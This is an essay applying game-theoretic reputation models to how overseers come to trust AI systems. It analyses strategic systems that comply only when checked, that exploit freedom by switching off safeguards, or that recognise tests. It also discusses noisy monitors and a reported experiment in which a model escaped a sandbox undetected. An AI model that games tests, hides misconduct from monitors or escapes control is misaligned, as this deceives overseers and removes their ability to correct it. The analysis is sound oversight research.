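# Does a good track record still earn an AI system trust when its conduct can bring permanent shutdown?

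## Trust between an AI system and its overseers as a repeated game

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which players face the same decision many times, so what a player does today can affect how others treat it tomorrow. Economists use such games to study reputation, such as why a firm maintains quality when customers cannot check before they buy, or why a government keeps inflation low when it would benefit from a surprise increase. The same models apply, at least roughly, to an AI system and its overseers. An overseer is whoever decides how much freedom a system gets and whether it keeps running, and may be the developer, a customer or a regulator. Overseers see only part of what drives a system's behaviour, so they judge it partly by its record.

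Some overseers use explicit rules to give an AI system more autonomy in stages. In autumn 2026 Utah's pilot programme admitted an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself to 500 patients while a physician reviews the results daily, and after that physicians check a weekly sample. Clinical pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the state may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The acne system can pick only from preapproved treatments, so the pilot tests its competence more than its motives.

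Anthropic intends a similar arrangement for its general-purpose Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a document Anthropic uses to train them, ties trust in any agent to insight into its intentions and abilities, which can come from direct checks, a track record, or both. The document states that Anthropic aims to give the models more autonomy as trust increases. It also asks them not to undermine a legitimate decision to shut them down.

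### The trust game

Trust between an AI system and its overseer can be modeled as a simple two-player game. The overseer either trusts the system by giving it broad freedom or restricts it. The system either complies with the overseer's wishes or exploits whatever freedom it has. For example, an overseer might give a coding agent access to live systems or confine it to a sealed test environment, and the agent might exploit its freedom by switching off a safeguard to finish sooner. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the AI system's payoff first and the overseer's second.

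| | Overseer trusts | Overseer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI system complies | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AI system exploits | 3, −9 | 1, 0 |

The system gains 2 from being trusted, whether it complies or exploits, and an extra 1 from exploiting, whether the overseer trusts or restricts it. The overseer gains a little from trusting a system that complies, loses nine times as much from trusting one that exploits, and gets nothing from restricting the system in either case. Calling the AI system a player assumes only that its conduct responds to consequences as these payoffs describe. Whether deployed models respond this way is a separate question.

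A best response is the action that gives a player the most, given what it expects the other side to do. Suppose the overseer expects compliance with probability p. Trusting then brings it, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9) = 10p − 9,

and restricting brings 0. So the overseer trusts only if p is at least 90%, and at exactly 90% it is indifferent.

The system does better by exploiting than by complying, whether the overseer trusts it (3 against 2) or restricts it (1 against 0). An overseer who knows the payoffs therefore expects exploitation and restricts, which leaves the system with 1 and the overseer with 0. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. Trust and compliance would be better for both sides, giving the system 2 and the overseer 1, but in a single round the system has no incentive to comply.

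If the system could publicly commit to complying before the overseer chose, the overseer would trust it and the system would get a payoff of 2. If it committed to exploiting, it would get 1. A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can secure by publicly committing to one fixed action. The term comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. In the trust game, the system's Stackelberg payoff is 2 and its Stackelberg action is to comply.

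A system could do slightly better by committing to comply exactly 90% of the time, at random. The overseer would still be just willing to trust it, and its average payoff would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. From here on, "Stackelberg payoff" means the value of committing to a single unvarying action, which is 2, because the extra 0.1 is small and a commitment to randomise is hard to recognise in a record that includes occasional acts of exploitation, as such a commitment would produce.

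The AI system's four payoffs are those of the firm in the "product-choice game", a textbook example that Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Repeated Games*' reputation survey

*Reputations in Repeated Games* works through a game in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The customer needs only an even chance of high effort for the customised product to be worth buying. The overseer needs a 90% chance of good conduct before trusting the AI system, because misplaced trust harms the overseer so much.

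### Playing it again and again

In the repeated version, the game is played every period, and no one can foresee a last period. The AI system is a long-run player, which means it is present throughout and cares about later periods. The overseer is a short-run player, which responds only to what it expects in the current period. According to Manea's *Reputation* (2016), the short-run player can be either a series of players who each stay for one period or a single very impatient player. An example of the first is a series of customers who each hire an agent for one job after reading all the earlier customers' reports. In the basic version, monitoring is exact, so every overseer knows everything the system did before.

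The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player values future payoffs. A payoff in the next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff in the period after that δ² times as much, and so on. Theorists usually multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ to put it on the scale of a single period, so a steady payoff of 2 per period is worth exactly 2. A patient player has a δ close to 1. At δ = 0.99, the current period carries only 1% of the total weight.

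Repetition alone can support trust. Suppose overseers trust the system as long as it has never exploited, and restrict it for ever after the first offence. Steady compliance is worth 2. Exploiting now brings 3 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 = 3 − 2δ.

For the AI system, compliance is at least as good as exploitation whenever δ is 1/2 or more. The overseers have no reason to deviate either, since they trust the system when they expect compliance and restrict it when they expect exploitation.

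This is only one equilibrium among many. In another, the overseers always restrict the system and the system always exploits them. However patient the system is, neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives the full range for the same long-run payoffs. Once δ reaches 1/2, equilibria exist for every value between 1 and 2. Whether good conduct benefits the system then depends on what its overseers happen to expect.

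If everyone already knows an AI system's payoffs, even a thousand acts of compliance give overseers no new reason to expect another, because, as Mailath and Samuelson point out, the game that follows any history is identical to the game at the start.

### Types and reputation

In the "chain store" game, a shop with branches in many towns faces one potential competitor after another and can fight each entrant at a cost to itself. If everyone knows which competitor is the last, the shop has no reason to fight that one, hence none to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. The theory therefore predicts that the shop never fights, which conflicts with common sense. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st entrant should think after watching the shop fight the first hundred. In 1982 Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts proposed a solution in which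 entrants begin with a small suspicion that they face a shop that always fights.

The same device works for the trust game. A player's type is whatever the others do not know about it. The strategic type of AI system has the payoffs in the table and behaves well only when doing so raises its payoff. The commitment type complies whatever the incentives. The system's reputation is the probability that overseers currently assign to its being the commitment type.

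Mailath describes the commitment type as a firm whose technology happens to guarantee high effort. The counterpart here would be an AI system that training has given a settled disposition to comply. Askell and Carlsmith seek something similar when they write that Claude's safety should not depend on its accepting their reasons for it. They also allow that the model may turn out less trustworthy than they describe, which is why overseers need to estimate the probability that it is the commitment type.

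Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells overseers how to update. Write μ for the system's reputation, and s for the probability with which overseers think a strategic type would comply this period. They expect compliance with probability μ + (1 − μ)s, and after seeing it they raise the reputation to

μ / [μ + (1 − μ)s].

One act of exploitation sends the reputation to zero, since the commitment type never exploits.

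If the system starts with a reputation of 10% and s is 50%, overseers expect compliance with probability 55%. That is below the 90% they need, so they restrict the system. If it complies anyway, its reputation rises to 18%, and after a second clean period to 31%. The expected chance of compliance reaches 89% after five clean periods and 94% after six, when the overseers start to trust the system. The 50% is only illustrative, because in equilibrium s has to match what a strategic type would find best.

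If s is 100%, the formula returns μ. The two types are then pooling, which means they behave alike, so conduct does not tell them apart. The reputation stays at 10% however long the clean record grows. Overseers still trust the system because they expect either type to comply. Wolitzky makes the general point that steady good conduct convinces others that it will continue, which is enough for the player's payoff even if they are not convinced that the player is committed.

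### Rewarded conduct and informative conduct

The claim that a good record earns trust has two meanings. Conduct is rewarded if overseers give a system more freedom with a clean record than they would without one. Conduct is informative if a system of good character is more likely to produce a clean record than a system of bad character, so that the record is evidence of which one the overseers have. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes much the same distinction. People may expect an agent "to do something", and repetition and the threat of punishment sustain that expectation. Or they may believe the agent "to be something", and update that belief by Bayes' rule. Cabral calls the first mechanism "trust" and the second "reputation", though economists have often used "reputation" for both.

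Either can hold without the other. Take a system with a reputation of 10% and a δ well above 1/2, and suppose first that overseers trust it until it exploits and then restrict it permanently. The strategic type complies in every period because compliance earns it 2 per period and restriction would leave it with 1. The commitment type also complies in every period, so the overseers learn nothing about which type they have. After a thousand periods without exploitation, the probability that the system is strategic is still 90%. If it then had a one-off chance to gain far more by exploiting than it would lose through restriction, the overseers should expect it to exploit with probability 90%.

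Suppose instead that a contract requires the overseers to restrict the same system for the first year and trust it from then on, whatever it has done. A strategic type loses nothing by exploiting, so it exploits from the first day, while the commitment type complies. The overseers therefore learn the system's type after one period. Its reputation rises from 10% to 100% if it complies and falls to zero if it exploits, but neither result changes how the overseers treat it.

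Overseers who were free to act on that discovery would cancel the contract. But a strategic type that foresaw this would then have a reason to comply on the first day, which would weaken the evidence the overseers were acting on. The more reliably overseers reward a clean record, the more reason a strategic type has to produce one, and the less overseers can infer about a system's character from that record.

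### When the game can end

Everything so far has assumed that another period always follows. A system that exploits faces restriction, but it stays in operation and can start to comply again. Real overseers can also shut a system down permanently, and may do so because of its conduct. The field's central result, Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 theorem, is that a patient player can secure roughly its Stackelberg payoff if others assign even a small probability to its being the commitment type. The proof requires many future periods, which a permanent shutdown would eliminate. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' own actions set the chance of a permanent end, and finds that a reputation can then be worthless even to a patient player whose every action is visible. If some actions can end the game permanently, how does that change the system's incentive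 to behave well and what overseers can learn from its record?

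## Why a patient player profits from a clean record

Much of the argument for reputation first appeared in work on the chain-store game between a shop and its successive competitors, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where a is more than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

| | Shop | Competitor |
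|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | a | 0 |
| Competitor enters, shop shares the market | 0 | b |
| Competitor enters, shop fights | −1 | b − 1 |

Selten predicted that every competitor enters and the shop never fights, but he found this implausible. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the problem to his game's assumption that all competitors are certain of the shop's payoffs and certain that everyone else is too. Under that assumption, they write, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior".

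In Kreps and Wilson's version of the 1982 solution, the commitment type always fights because it enjoys fighting. If b = 1/2, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. While many towns remain, a strategic shop would certainly fight, because sharing even once would reveal its type and bring in every later competitor. So with an initial reputation of 10%, competitors stay out even though they are 90% sure that the shop would lose money by fighting.

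The first competitor to enter is the third from the end. By then a strategic shop has so little future to protect that it fights only a third of the time. Allowing for the 10% chance that the shop is the commitment type, the probability of a fight is 40%, which is low enough for the competitor to risk entering. If the shop does fight, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

Much smaller doubts work nearly as well. With an initial reputation of one in a thousand, competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. For any initial reputation above zero, the shop's average payoff per town approaches *a* as the number of towns grows. If the initial reputation is zero, the average payoff is 0.

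Kreps and Wilson explain this jump by counting the competitors that might enter. A competitor enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most b. If the shop then fights, its reputation rises by a factor of at least 1/b under Bayes' rule. If the reputation starts above b^m, at most m competitors can have a positive probability of entering, whether the game has twenty towns or two thousand. They also credit Milgrom with the point that reputation can matter even when every competitor knows the shop's payoffs, if each is unsure whether the others know them.

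One could object that the result depends on which doubt the theorist assumes. As Wolitzky notes, a small chance that the shop always shares would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, at least in long finite games between long-run players, a theorist can support almost any payoffs better than those of the one-shot equilibrium by choosing a suitable small doubt.

### The 1989 theorem

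Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, got round this objection by not solving for the equilibrium at all. Instead they asked how much the long-run player could be sure of getting if it took its Stackelberg action in every period. Any equilibrium has to give it at least that much, since otherwise it would switch. For the trust game, their premises are these:

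1. The AI system's type is fixed from the start and never changes.
2. Overseers initially give some positive probability, however small, to the type that always complies.
3. Every overseer observes exactly what the system did in all earlier periods.
4. Overseers are short-run players, so each does what is best for the current period given what it expects.
5. The system is very patient, with δ close to 1.
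6. The game never ends.

A sufficiently patient strategic type gets nearly its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for a given initial reputation and any margin ε above zero, there is a level of patience beyond which the strategic type's average payoff is at least 2 − ε in every equilibrium. The result still holds if overseers suspect other commitment types, such as a system that always exploits, as long as they also consider the type that always complies possible.

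The theorem applies to games in which both sides move at once. In the trust game, the system therefore acts even when overseers restrict it, as a coding agent does in a sealed test environment, and later overseers see what it did there. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the result needs modifying for other games, where observers may be unable to tell the long-run player's different plans apart.

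### The proof

The proof follows a strategic system that simply complies in every period, whether or not this is its best plan. Write μ for its reputation and c for the probability with which overseers expect compliance in the current period, counting all types. The commitment type complies for certain, so after seeing compliance overseers revise the reputation to

μ / c.

A short-run overseer restricts the system only if c is at most 0.9, so whenever the system complies under restriction, its reputation is multiplied by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This step uses premise 4, since an overseer who cared about later periods might restrict the system for other reasons. When overseers trust the system, c is at most 1, so compliance cannot lower its reputation. That conclusion depends on premise 1, because if the system's type could change, its reputation could fall even while its record stayed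 clean.

Let μ₀ be the initial reputation. After n restricted periods, the reputation is at least μ₀/0.9ⁿ. It is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1:

μ₀ / 0.9ⁿ ≤ 1, and therefore n ≤ ln μ₀ / ln 0.9.

If the initial reputation is 1%, the right-hand side is 43.7, so overseers can restrict an always-compliant system in at most 43 periods. Forty-three increases of this size take the reputation from 1% to 93%, and one more would take it past 100%.

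It remains to turn this count into a payoff. Compliance earns the system 0 in a restricted period and 2 in any other. Since the system discounts later payoffs, the worst case for it is that all 43 restricted periods come first. Its average payoff is then

(1 − δ⁴³) × 0 + δ⁴³ × 2 = 2δ⁴³.

The guarantee is about 1.30 when δ is 0.99, 1.92 when δ is 0.999 and 1.99 when δ is 0.9999. The number 43 does not depend on δ, so the guarantee approaches 2 as δ approaches 1, which completes the proof. A system that exploits in every period gets at least 1 whatever the overseers do, so the guarantee improves on that only when δ is above about 0.984.

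According to Wolitzky, the overseers need only respond optimally to some conjecture about a strategic system's plan, even if it is wrong, and the system must respond optimally to them. But their conjecture does affect how fast they learn. If they are certain that a strategic type will exploit, one act of compliance raises the system's reputation from 1% to 100%. If they expect a strategic type to comply half the time, they begin to trust the system after nine restricted periods. They learn slowest when they expect it to comply a little less than 90% of the time, because compliance then hardly surprises them, yet they still consider it too unlikely to justify trust. Only expectations close to this can produce anything like 43 restricted periods.

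### Small doubts and cautious overseers

The table shows the largest possible number of restricted periods for a system that always complies. This bound depends on the system's initial reputation and on how sure overseers must be before they trust it.

| Initial reputation | Overseers need 50% | Overseers need 90% | Overseers need 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 21 | 229 |
| 1% | 6 | 43 | 458 |
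| 0.1% | 9 | 65 | 687 |

The three thresholds correspond to overseers who lose 1, 9 or 99 times as much from misplaced trust as they gain from trust that the system honours. At the 90% threshold, making the initial reputation ten times smaller adds only about 22 periods. Even an initial reputation of one in a million allows no more than 131 periods, which at δ = 0.999 still guarantees the system an average payoff of 1.75. Wolitzky notes that, in general, the shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff is proportional to 1 − δ times the logarithm of the initial reputation, so the shortfall can be small even when the initial reputation is far smaller than 1 − δ. But for any fixed δ, the guarantee disappears as the initial reputation goes to zero.

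The system's guarantee falls much more when its overseers are cautious. If they need to be 99% sure, a system with an initial reputation of 1% and a δ of 0.99 has a guarantee of only 0.02, far less than it could get by always exploiting. With a δ of 0.999, the guarantee is 1.26. I expect the 99% column to apply wherever a single act of exploitation could do great damage, and in those cases the theorem requires a very patient system.

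### Why permanent distrust breaks down

When overseers know that the system is strategic, permanent distrust remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the system is. Its payoff is 1, the lowest in the range from 1 to 2. That range is an instance of a folk theorem. Manea notes that Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin proved the theorem for games between a long-run player and short-run players.

Suppose the overseers now give a 1% probability to the commitment type but still plan to restrict the system forever, while a strategic type plans always to exploit. If a strategic system complied once, it would give up a payoff of 1, but the overseers would become certain that it was the commitment type. If it kept complying, its average payoff would be 2δ, which is more than 1 for any δ above 1/2. It would therefore abandon the plan to exploit, so permanent distrust is no longer an equilibrium.

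Less extreme forms of distrust have the same problem. Mailath and Samuelson suppose that an equilibrium gives a very patient long-run player a payoff close to 1. The short-run players would then have to expect bad conduct in many periods. A long-run player that always behaved well would repeatedly surprise them, and each surprise would raise its reputation by more than some fixed proportion, which cannot go on indefinitely.

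In the trust game, overseers' doubt about whether a patient system is strategic removes the equilibria in which good conduct goes unrewarded, but it does not raise the system's payoff above the highest that repetition alone could give. If overseers observe conduct only with noise, the doubt can raise the payoff above anything a known strategic type could get. However, Vong (2026) proves in *The fragility of reputation effects* that slightly wrong beliefs about the signals a commitment type produces can cancel this effect.

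### What the overseers get

The theorem sets a lower bound on the system's payoff but not on the overseers'. It also does not imply that a strategic system always complies. Steady compliance would earn the system nearly 2, but some other pattern of conduct may earn as much.

Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how far such a pattern can depart from steady good conduct. They keep the premises of the 1989 theorem, with a single commitment type, and calculate how often a very patient strategic type takes its Stackelberg action, giving earlier periods more weight. The answer can be anything from 100% down to a minimum, which in the product-choice game is

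γ(1 − c) / (1 − γc).

Here γ is the probability of good conduct that the short-run player requires, and c is now the long-run player's gain from misbehaving divided by its gain from being trusted. In the trust game, γ is 0.9 and c is 1/2, because exploiting brings an extra 1 and trust brings an extra 2. The minimum is then 9/11, or about 82%.

A simple arrangement shows where the 9/11 comes from. Suppose the system has exploited once, so overseers know it is strategic. They then trust it, and while they do, it complies at random 90% of the time. After each further exploitation they restrict it for about one period, in which it exploits again, and then return to trusting it. On average, it therefore complies in about 9 of every 11 periods. The system gains 1 by exploiting their trust and loses 1 from the restriction that follows, so a very patient system is willing to randomise. The overseers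 expect 90% compliance, so they are only just willing to trust it.

In a typical run of eleven periods under this arrangement, the system complies with trusting overseers nine times, exploits their trust once, and spends one period under restriction. Its payoffs total 9 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 22, an average of 2 per period. The overseers gain 1 nine times and lose 9 once, for a total of 0, the same as if they had never trusted the system. The theorem is consistent with both this equilibrium and another in which the strategic type always complies and the overseers get 1 in every period.

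Li and Pei use their formula to show that taxing a firm's high-end product or subsidising its low-end one makes customers demand more assurance of effort, which raises the minimum rate of effort. The equivalent for an AI system would be to make broad freedom less worthwhile for overseers to grant, or restricted use more worthwhile. The minimum rate of compliance is 33% if overseers need 50% assurance, 82% if they need 90%, and 98% if they need 99%. But moving from 90% to 99% also raises the maximum number of restricted periods from 43 to 458 when the system's initial reputation is 1%. Stricter overseers can therefore count on better conduct from a strategic system, provided it is patient enough to care about what happens after such a long period of distrust.

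The theorem also does not determine when the restricted periods occur. The guarantee is calculated with all 43 at the start, the worst case for the system, but they can come later or be scattered. For example, if both types behave identically for the first thousand periods, the system's reputation is still 1% at the end. If overseers then begin to doubt that a strategic type will keep complying, all 43 restricted periods may still lie ahead. A period of compliance counts toward the 43 only if overseers were doubtful enough to restrict the system during it. The system benefits from the trust that follows only if it is still running by then, which premise 6 assumes.

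### When overseers have other evidence about the type

The counting argument also requires that overseers learn about the system's type only from its conduct. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, drop this condition in the chain-store game. At the end of each period, everyone sees news about whether the shop is the type that always fights, and this news does not depend on what the shop has done. If the shop is strategic, the news tends to lower its reputation over time, even if it has fought every competitor so far. The shop may therefore have to rebuild its reputation repeatedly, and there is no longer a fixed limit on how often.

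Dilmé and Kolb ask whether the shop can still keep out all the early competitors when the game is very long, however small its initial reputation. They find that it can if the cost of a fight is at or below a certain threshold, and otherwise cannot. Without news, enough patience would justify any fixed cost, because the value of keeping competitors out for ever grows without limit as δ approaches 1. With news, the threshold approaches a finite number:

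v × (E[τ] − 1).

In this formula, v is the shop's gain in each period when a competitor stays out. A fight lifts the shop's reputation above the level at which competitors enter, and τ is the number of periods until news brings it back down to that level. E[τ] is the average of τ for a strategic shop. For example, if v is 1 and the average is six periods, full deterrence fails when a fight costs more than 5, however patient the shop is. If the shop's initial reputation is also low enough, the first competitor enters. As the news becomes nearly conclusive, the outcome approaches Selten's original prediction, and as the news becomes uninformative, the 1982 result returns.

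The direct checks that Askell and Carlsmith mention alongside a track record could supply this kind of evidence about an AI system. The chain-store game differs from the trust game in its order of moves and its known last period, so the numerical threshold does not carry over, but the mechanism plausibly does. Checks that reveal motives give overseers evidence that a clean record may not. They also reduce what a strategic system can gain from a clean record, because the system can expect the checks to gradually erode any reputation it earns by complying.

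## What overseers can observe, and what a clean record then shows

The 1989 theorem assumes that every overseer knows exactly what the system did in every earlier period. Overseers of a deployed model usually have less exact evidence, such as alerts from an automated monitor, a sample of human-read transcripts, or customer complaints. This evidence sometimes flags a system that complied and sometimes misses one that exploited.

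Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to noisy monitoring in 1992. The guarantee still holds if overseers can use the reports to distinguish steady compliance statistically from other conduct. This requires that no other conduct, including any random mixture of actions, produces every kind of report at the same rate as steady compliance.

### A bound for noisy reports

Mailath and Samuelson set out a short proof of the extension that Olivier Gossner published in 2011. Suppose a monitor issues either a clean or a flagged report after each period, and overseers forecast beforehand how likely a clean one is. Gossner measures the error in that forecast by its relative entropy. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each report's true probability divided by its forecast probability, and average this over the reports that compliance actually produces. The result is zero if the forecast is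 exactly right and positive otherwise. Write dₜ for the error in period t and μ₀ for the initial reputation. If the system complies in every period, then

E[d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …] ≤ −ln μ₀.

The bound holds because overseers initially give the commitment type a probability of μ₀. They therefore give any record that an always-compliant system produces at least μ₀ times its true probability, so the logarithm of the true probability divided by theirs cannot exceed −ln μ₀. When error is measured by relative entropy, the errors of single periods add up to the error for the whole record, so their sum has the same limit.

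The total error is at most 4.6 when the initial reputation is 1%. Under exact monitoring, an overseer who restricts a system that then complies makes an error of at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. Dividing 4.6 by 0.105 gives a limit of 43 restricted periods, the same as in the earlier counting argument. With a noisy monitor, an overseer who expects 90% compliance forecasts nearly the same reports as one who expects 100%. Each restricted period then adds less error, so more of them are possible.

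| Clean reports after compliance | Clean reports after exploitation | Most restricted periods, on average | Guaranteed payoff at δ = 0.9999 | Best payoff if known to be strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 43 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 99% | 10% | 65 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 95% | 50% | about 330 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| 67% | 33% | about 1,900 | 1.62 | 1 |

The last column uses a formula that Vong gives for the product-choice game. If p is the chance of a clean report after good conduct and q the chance after bad conduct, a patient player whom everyone knows to be strategic can get a payoff of at most 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), or 1 if that is larger. Noise lowers this maximum because overseers have to restrict the player after some flagged reports to deter exploitation, and some of those reports are false alarms. With the worst monitor in the table, these restrictions cancel the entire gain from being trusted.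 With that monitor and δ = 0.9999, a 1% chance that the system is the commitment type raises its payoff from 1 to at least 1.62. At δ = 0.999, the system is guaranteed nothing with the same monitor and only 1.34 with the monitor in the row above.

Some real monitors may be no better than the third row. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*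 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That experiment used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The 45% figure measures how well the monitor works against a model that is trying to escape, and is weak evidence of how often a model would try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

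### Reputations that wear off

Under a noisy monitor, a strategic system can build a reputation but cannot keep it permanently. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that a strategic system's reputation eventually falls to zero in every equilibrium. They assume that any report can follow good conduct, and that enough reports would reveal how often a system complies. They also assume that the short-run player has a single best response to the commitment type, and that good conduct is not the system's best choice in a single round. The trust game with a fallible monitor meets these conditions.

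To see why, suppose a strategic system could keep a reputation of 30% forever. If overseers' beliefs have stopped moving, they no longer learn anything from the reports, so they must expect a strategic system to comply just as the commitment type does. They would then attribute a flagged report to bad luck and go on trusting the system. The system would therefore exploit now and then, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

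Overseers might try to deter exploitation by restricting the system after each flagged report. But a short-run overseer has reason to do so only if it expects a strategic system to exploit its trust in that period. A strategic system would then behave differently from one that always complies, so overseers would start learning again which type they face. Exact monitoring avoids this problem because a strategic system would be certain to lose its whole reputation if it exploited that trust, which can keep it compliant for ever.

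This is consistent with the payoff guarantee, which concerns the whole stream of payoffs, valued from the start. The loss of reputation may come so late that a patient system gives it little weight. According to work by Kalai and Lehrer that Mailath and Samuelson cite, once the reputation is gone, play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the system is strategic.

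The result means that overseers will identify a strategic system if its noisy record is long enough. But the theorem doesn't specify how long that takes, and identification depends on misconduct. Take the monitor that clears 95% of compliant periods and 50% of exploitative ones, and suppose overseers know that a strategic system would exploit in 10% of periods. If they face such a system, their odds that it is the commitment type typically halve every 41 periods. If the known rate is only 1%, halving the odds takes about 3,300 periods. Misconduct that is ten times rarer takes about eighty times as long to detect because it is harder to distinguish from the monitor's false alarms.

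### When overseers misread the reports

Overseers can also see every action without knowing whether it was a good one. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) study a long-run player who receives private information before each action. Short-run players later learn the actions but not that information. The long-run player can therefore gain a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for taking it in the right circumstances.

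Suppose a coding agent sees that one in ten of its changes is risky, and its overseers want it to refer exactly those to a human reviewer. They can check that it refers 10% of its changes, but not whether those are the risky ones. If referring a safe change lowers the agent's utility by 1 and referring a risky one lowers it by 3, the agent does best by meeting the 10% rate with safe changes only, and its record looks perfect. If the two losses are swapped, the agent does best by referring the risky changes. The record is the same, but overseers can infer that the agent is referring the right ones.

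Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient player can still secure its Stackelberg payoff in the second kind of case if its desired strategy is better for it than any other way of matching actions to information that would produce the same frequencies. They call such a strategy "confound-defeating". Overseers must also be able to tell different commitment types apart statistically. So when the private information matters, a good record can only be as convincing as overseers' knowledge of the system's incentives.

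Overseers may also be unsure what their reports mean. In 2025, Deb and Ishii found that this uncertainty undermines reputation. As Vong explains their result, the same signal can indicate good or bad conduct, depending on the state of the world. Few alerts might mean that an agent rarely breaks rules, or that it has learned to break them in ways the monitor does not catch. Overseers could predict the number of alerts perfectly and still have no reason to trust the system. Vong shows that uncertainty about a monitor's accuracy is harmless by itself if overseers consider the true accuracy possible and they should respond to a given pattern of reports in the same way whatever the accuracy.

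Vong's own theorem concerns overseers who have ruled out the truth about how the monitor behaves. Suppose the monitor clears 95% of compliant periods, but overseers believe it would clear a committed system 95.1% of the time and a strategic system that chose to comply 95% of the time. No system can reach 95.1%, so a long record always fits the strategic explanation slightly better, and even a system that always complies gradually loses its reputation for commitment. However small the overseers' mistake, a sufficiently patient system gets at most what it could get if everyone knew it was strategic, plus a margin that shrinks with the mistake.

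The qualification about patience matters a great deal here. If overseers expect a strategic system to comply throughout, a mistake of a tenth of a percentage point halves the odds on the commitment type about every 65,000 periods, while a mistake of a full percentage point halves them about every 570. Overseers will hardly notice the smaller mistake's effects in any realistic period of use, but the larger one could matter within a few thousand tasks.

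The benefit of reputation disappears when overseers expect a higher share of clean reports from a trustworthy system than any system can deliver. If they instead believe that a committed system would get 94% clean reports, a strategic system can match that by exploiting very occasionally, and the benefit survives. Expecting too much seems an easy mistake to make with AI systems, since someone who has never seen a trustworthy one run for a year may underestimate how many false alarms it would cause. Vong notes a similar problem with workers, whose good results observers may attribute to easy tasks.

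### How much a clean record says about character

These theorems mostly concern whether the system benefits from a good record. To judge its character from the record, overseers need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if the system is of good character divided by its probability if it is not. By Bayes' rule, they multiply their initial odds of good character by this ratio. Under pooling, the ratio for a clean record is 1.

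Complete pooling is an extreme case. More realistically, a strategic system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose such a system never misbehaves on tasks it recognises as tests but misbehaves on 1% of the others, while a system of good character never misbehaves. Overseers initially consider the two types equally likely, then see 1,000 clean tests.

A strategic system that recognises none of the 1,000 tests would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The likelihood ratio is about 23,000, and the probability of good character rises from 50% to 99.996%. If the system recognises 96% of the tests, only the other 40 carry any information, and it would pass all 40 with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability of good character rises only to about 60%.

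The next table also covers misconduct that is ten times rarer.

| Share of 1,000 clean tests recognised | Good character, if a strategic system misbehaves on 1% of unrecognised tasks | Good character, if it misbehaves on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.996% | 73% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 62% |
| 96% | 60% | 51% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If overseers know how often a strategic system would recognise tests, they can compensate by running more of them. At a 96% recognition rate, they need 25,000 clean tests to learn as much as from 1,000 unrecognised ones. If they don't know the rate, more tests cannot fully compensate. Suppose they give a 10% chance that a strategic system would recognise every test, and otherwise assume it would recognise none. A strategic system then has at least a 10% chance of a perfect record, however many tests they run. The likelihood ratio in favour of good character therefore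 cannot exceed 10, and overseers who start from even odds cannot become more than 91% confident that the system has good character. To become more confident, they need a different sort of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, or tests they have good reason to think the model could not recognise.

Tests that a system recognises as tests still predict how it will behave when it thinks someone is checking. If it will always think this in real use, its overseers may not need to know more. A clean record on these tests gives much less assurance about tasks where the system is confident nobody will look.

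### Systems that suspect a test

The 96% in this illustration matches a figure from AISI's tests. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Considering the possibility is different from recognising a test. If a model also considered it in 96% of real tasks, the thought would not help it distinguish tests from real tasks. To put a number in the table, overseers would need to know how much more often the thought arises in tests, and how much it changes what the model does.

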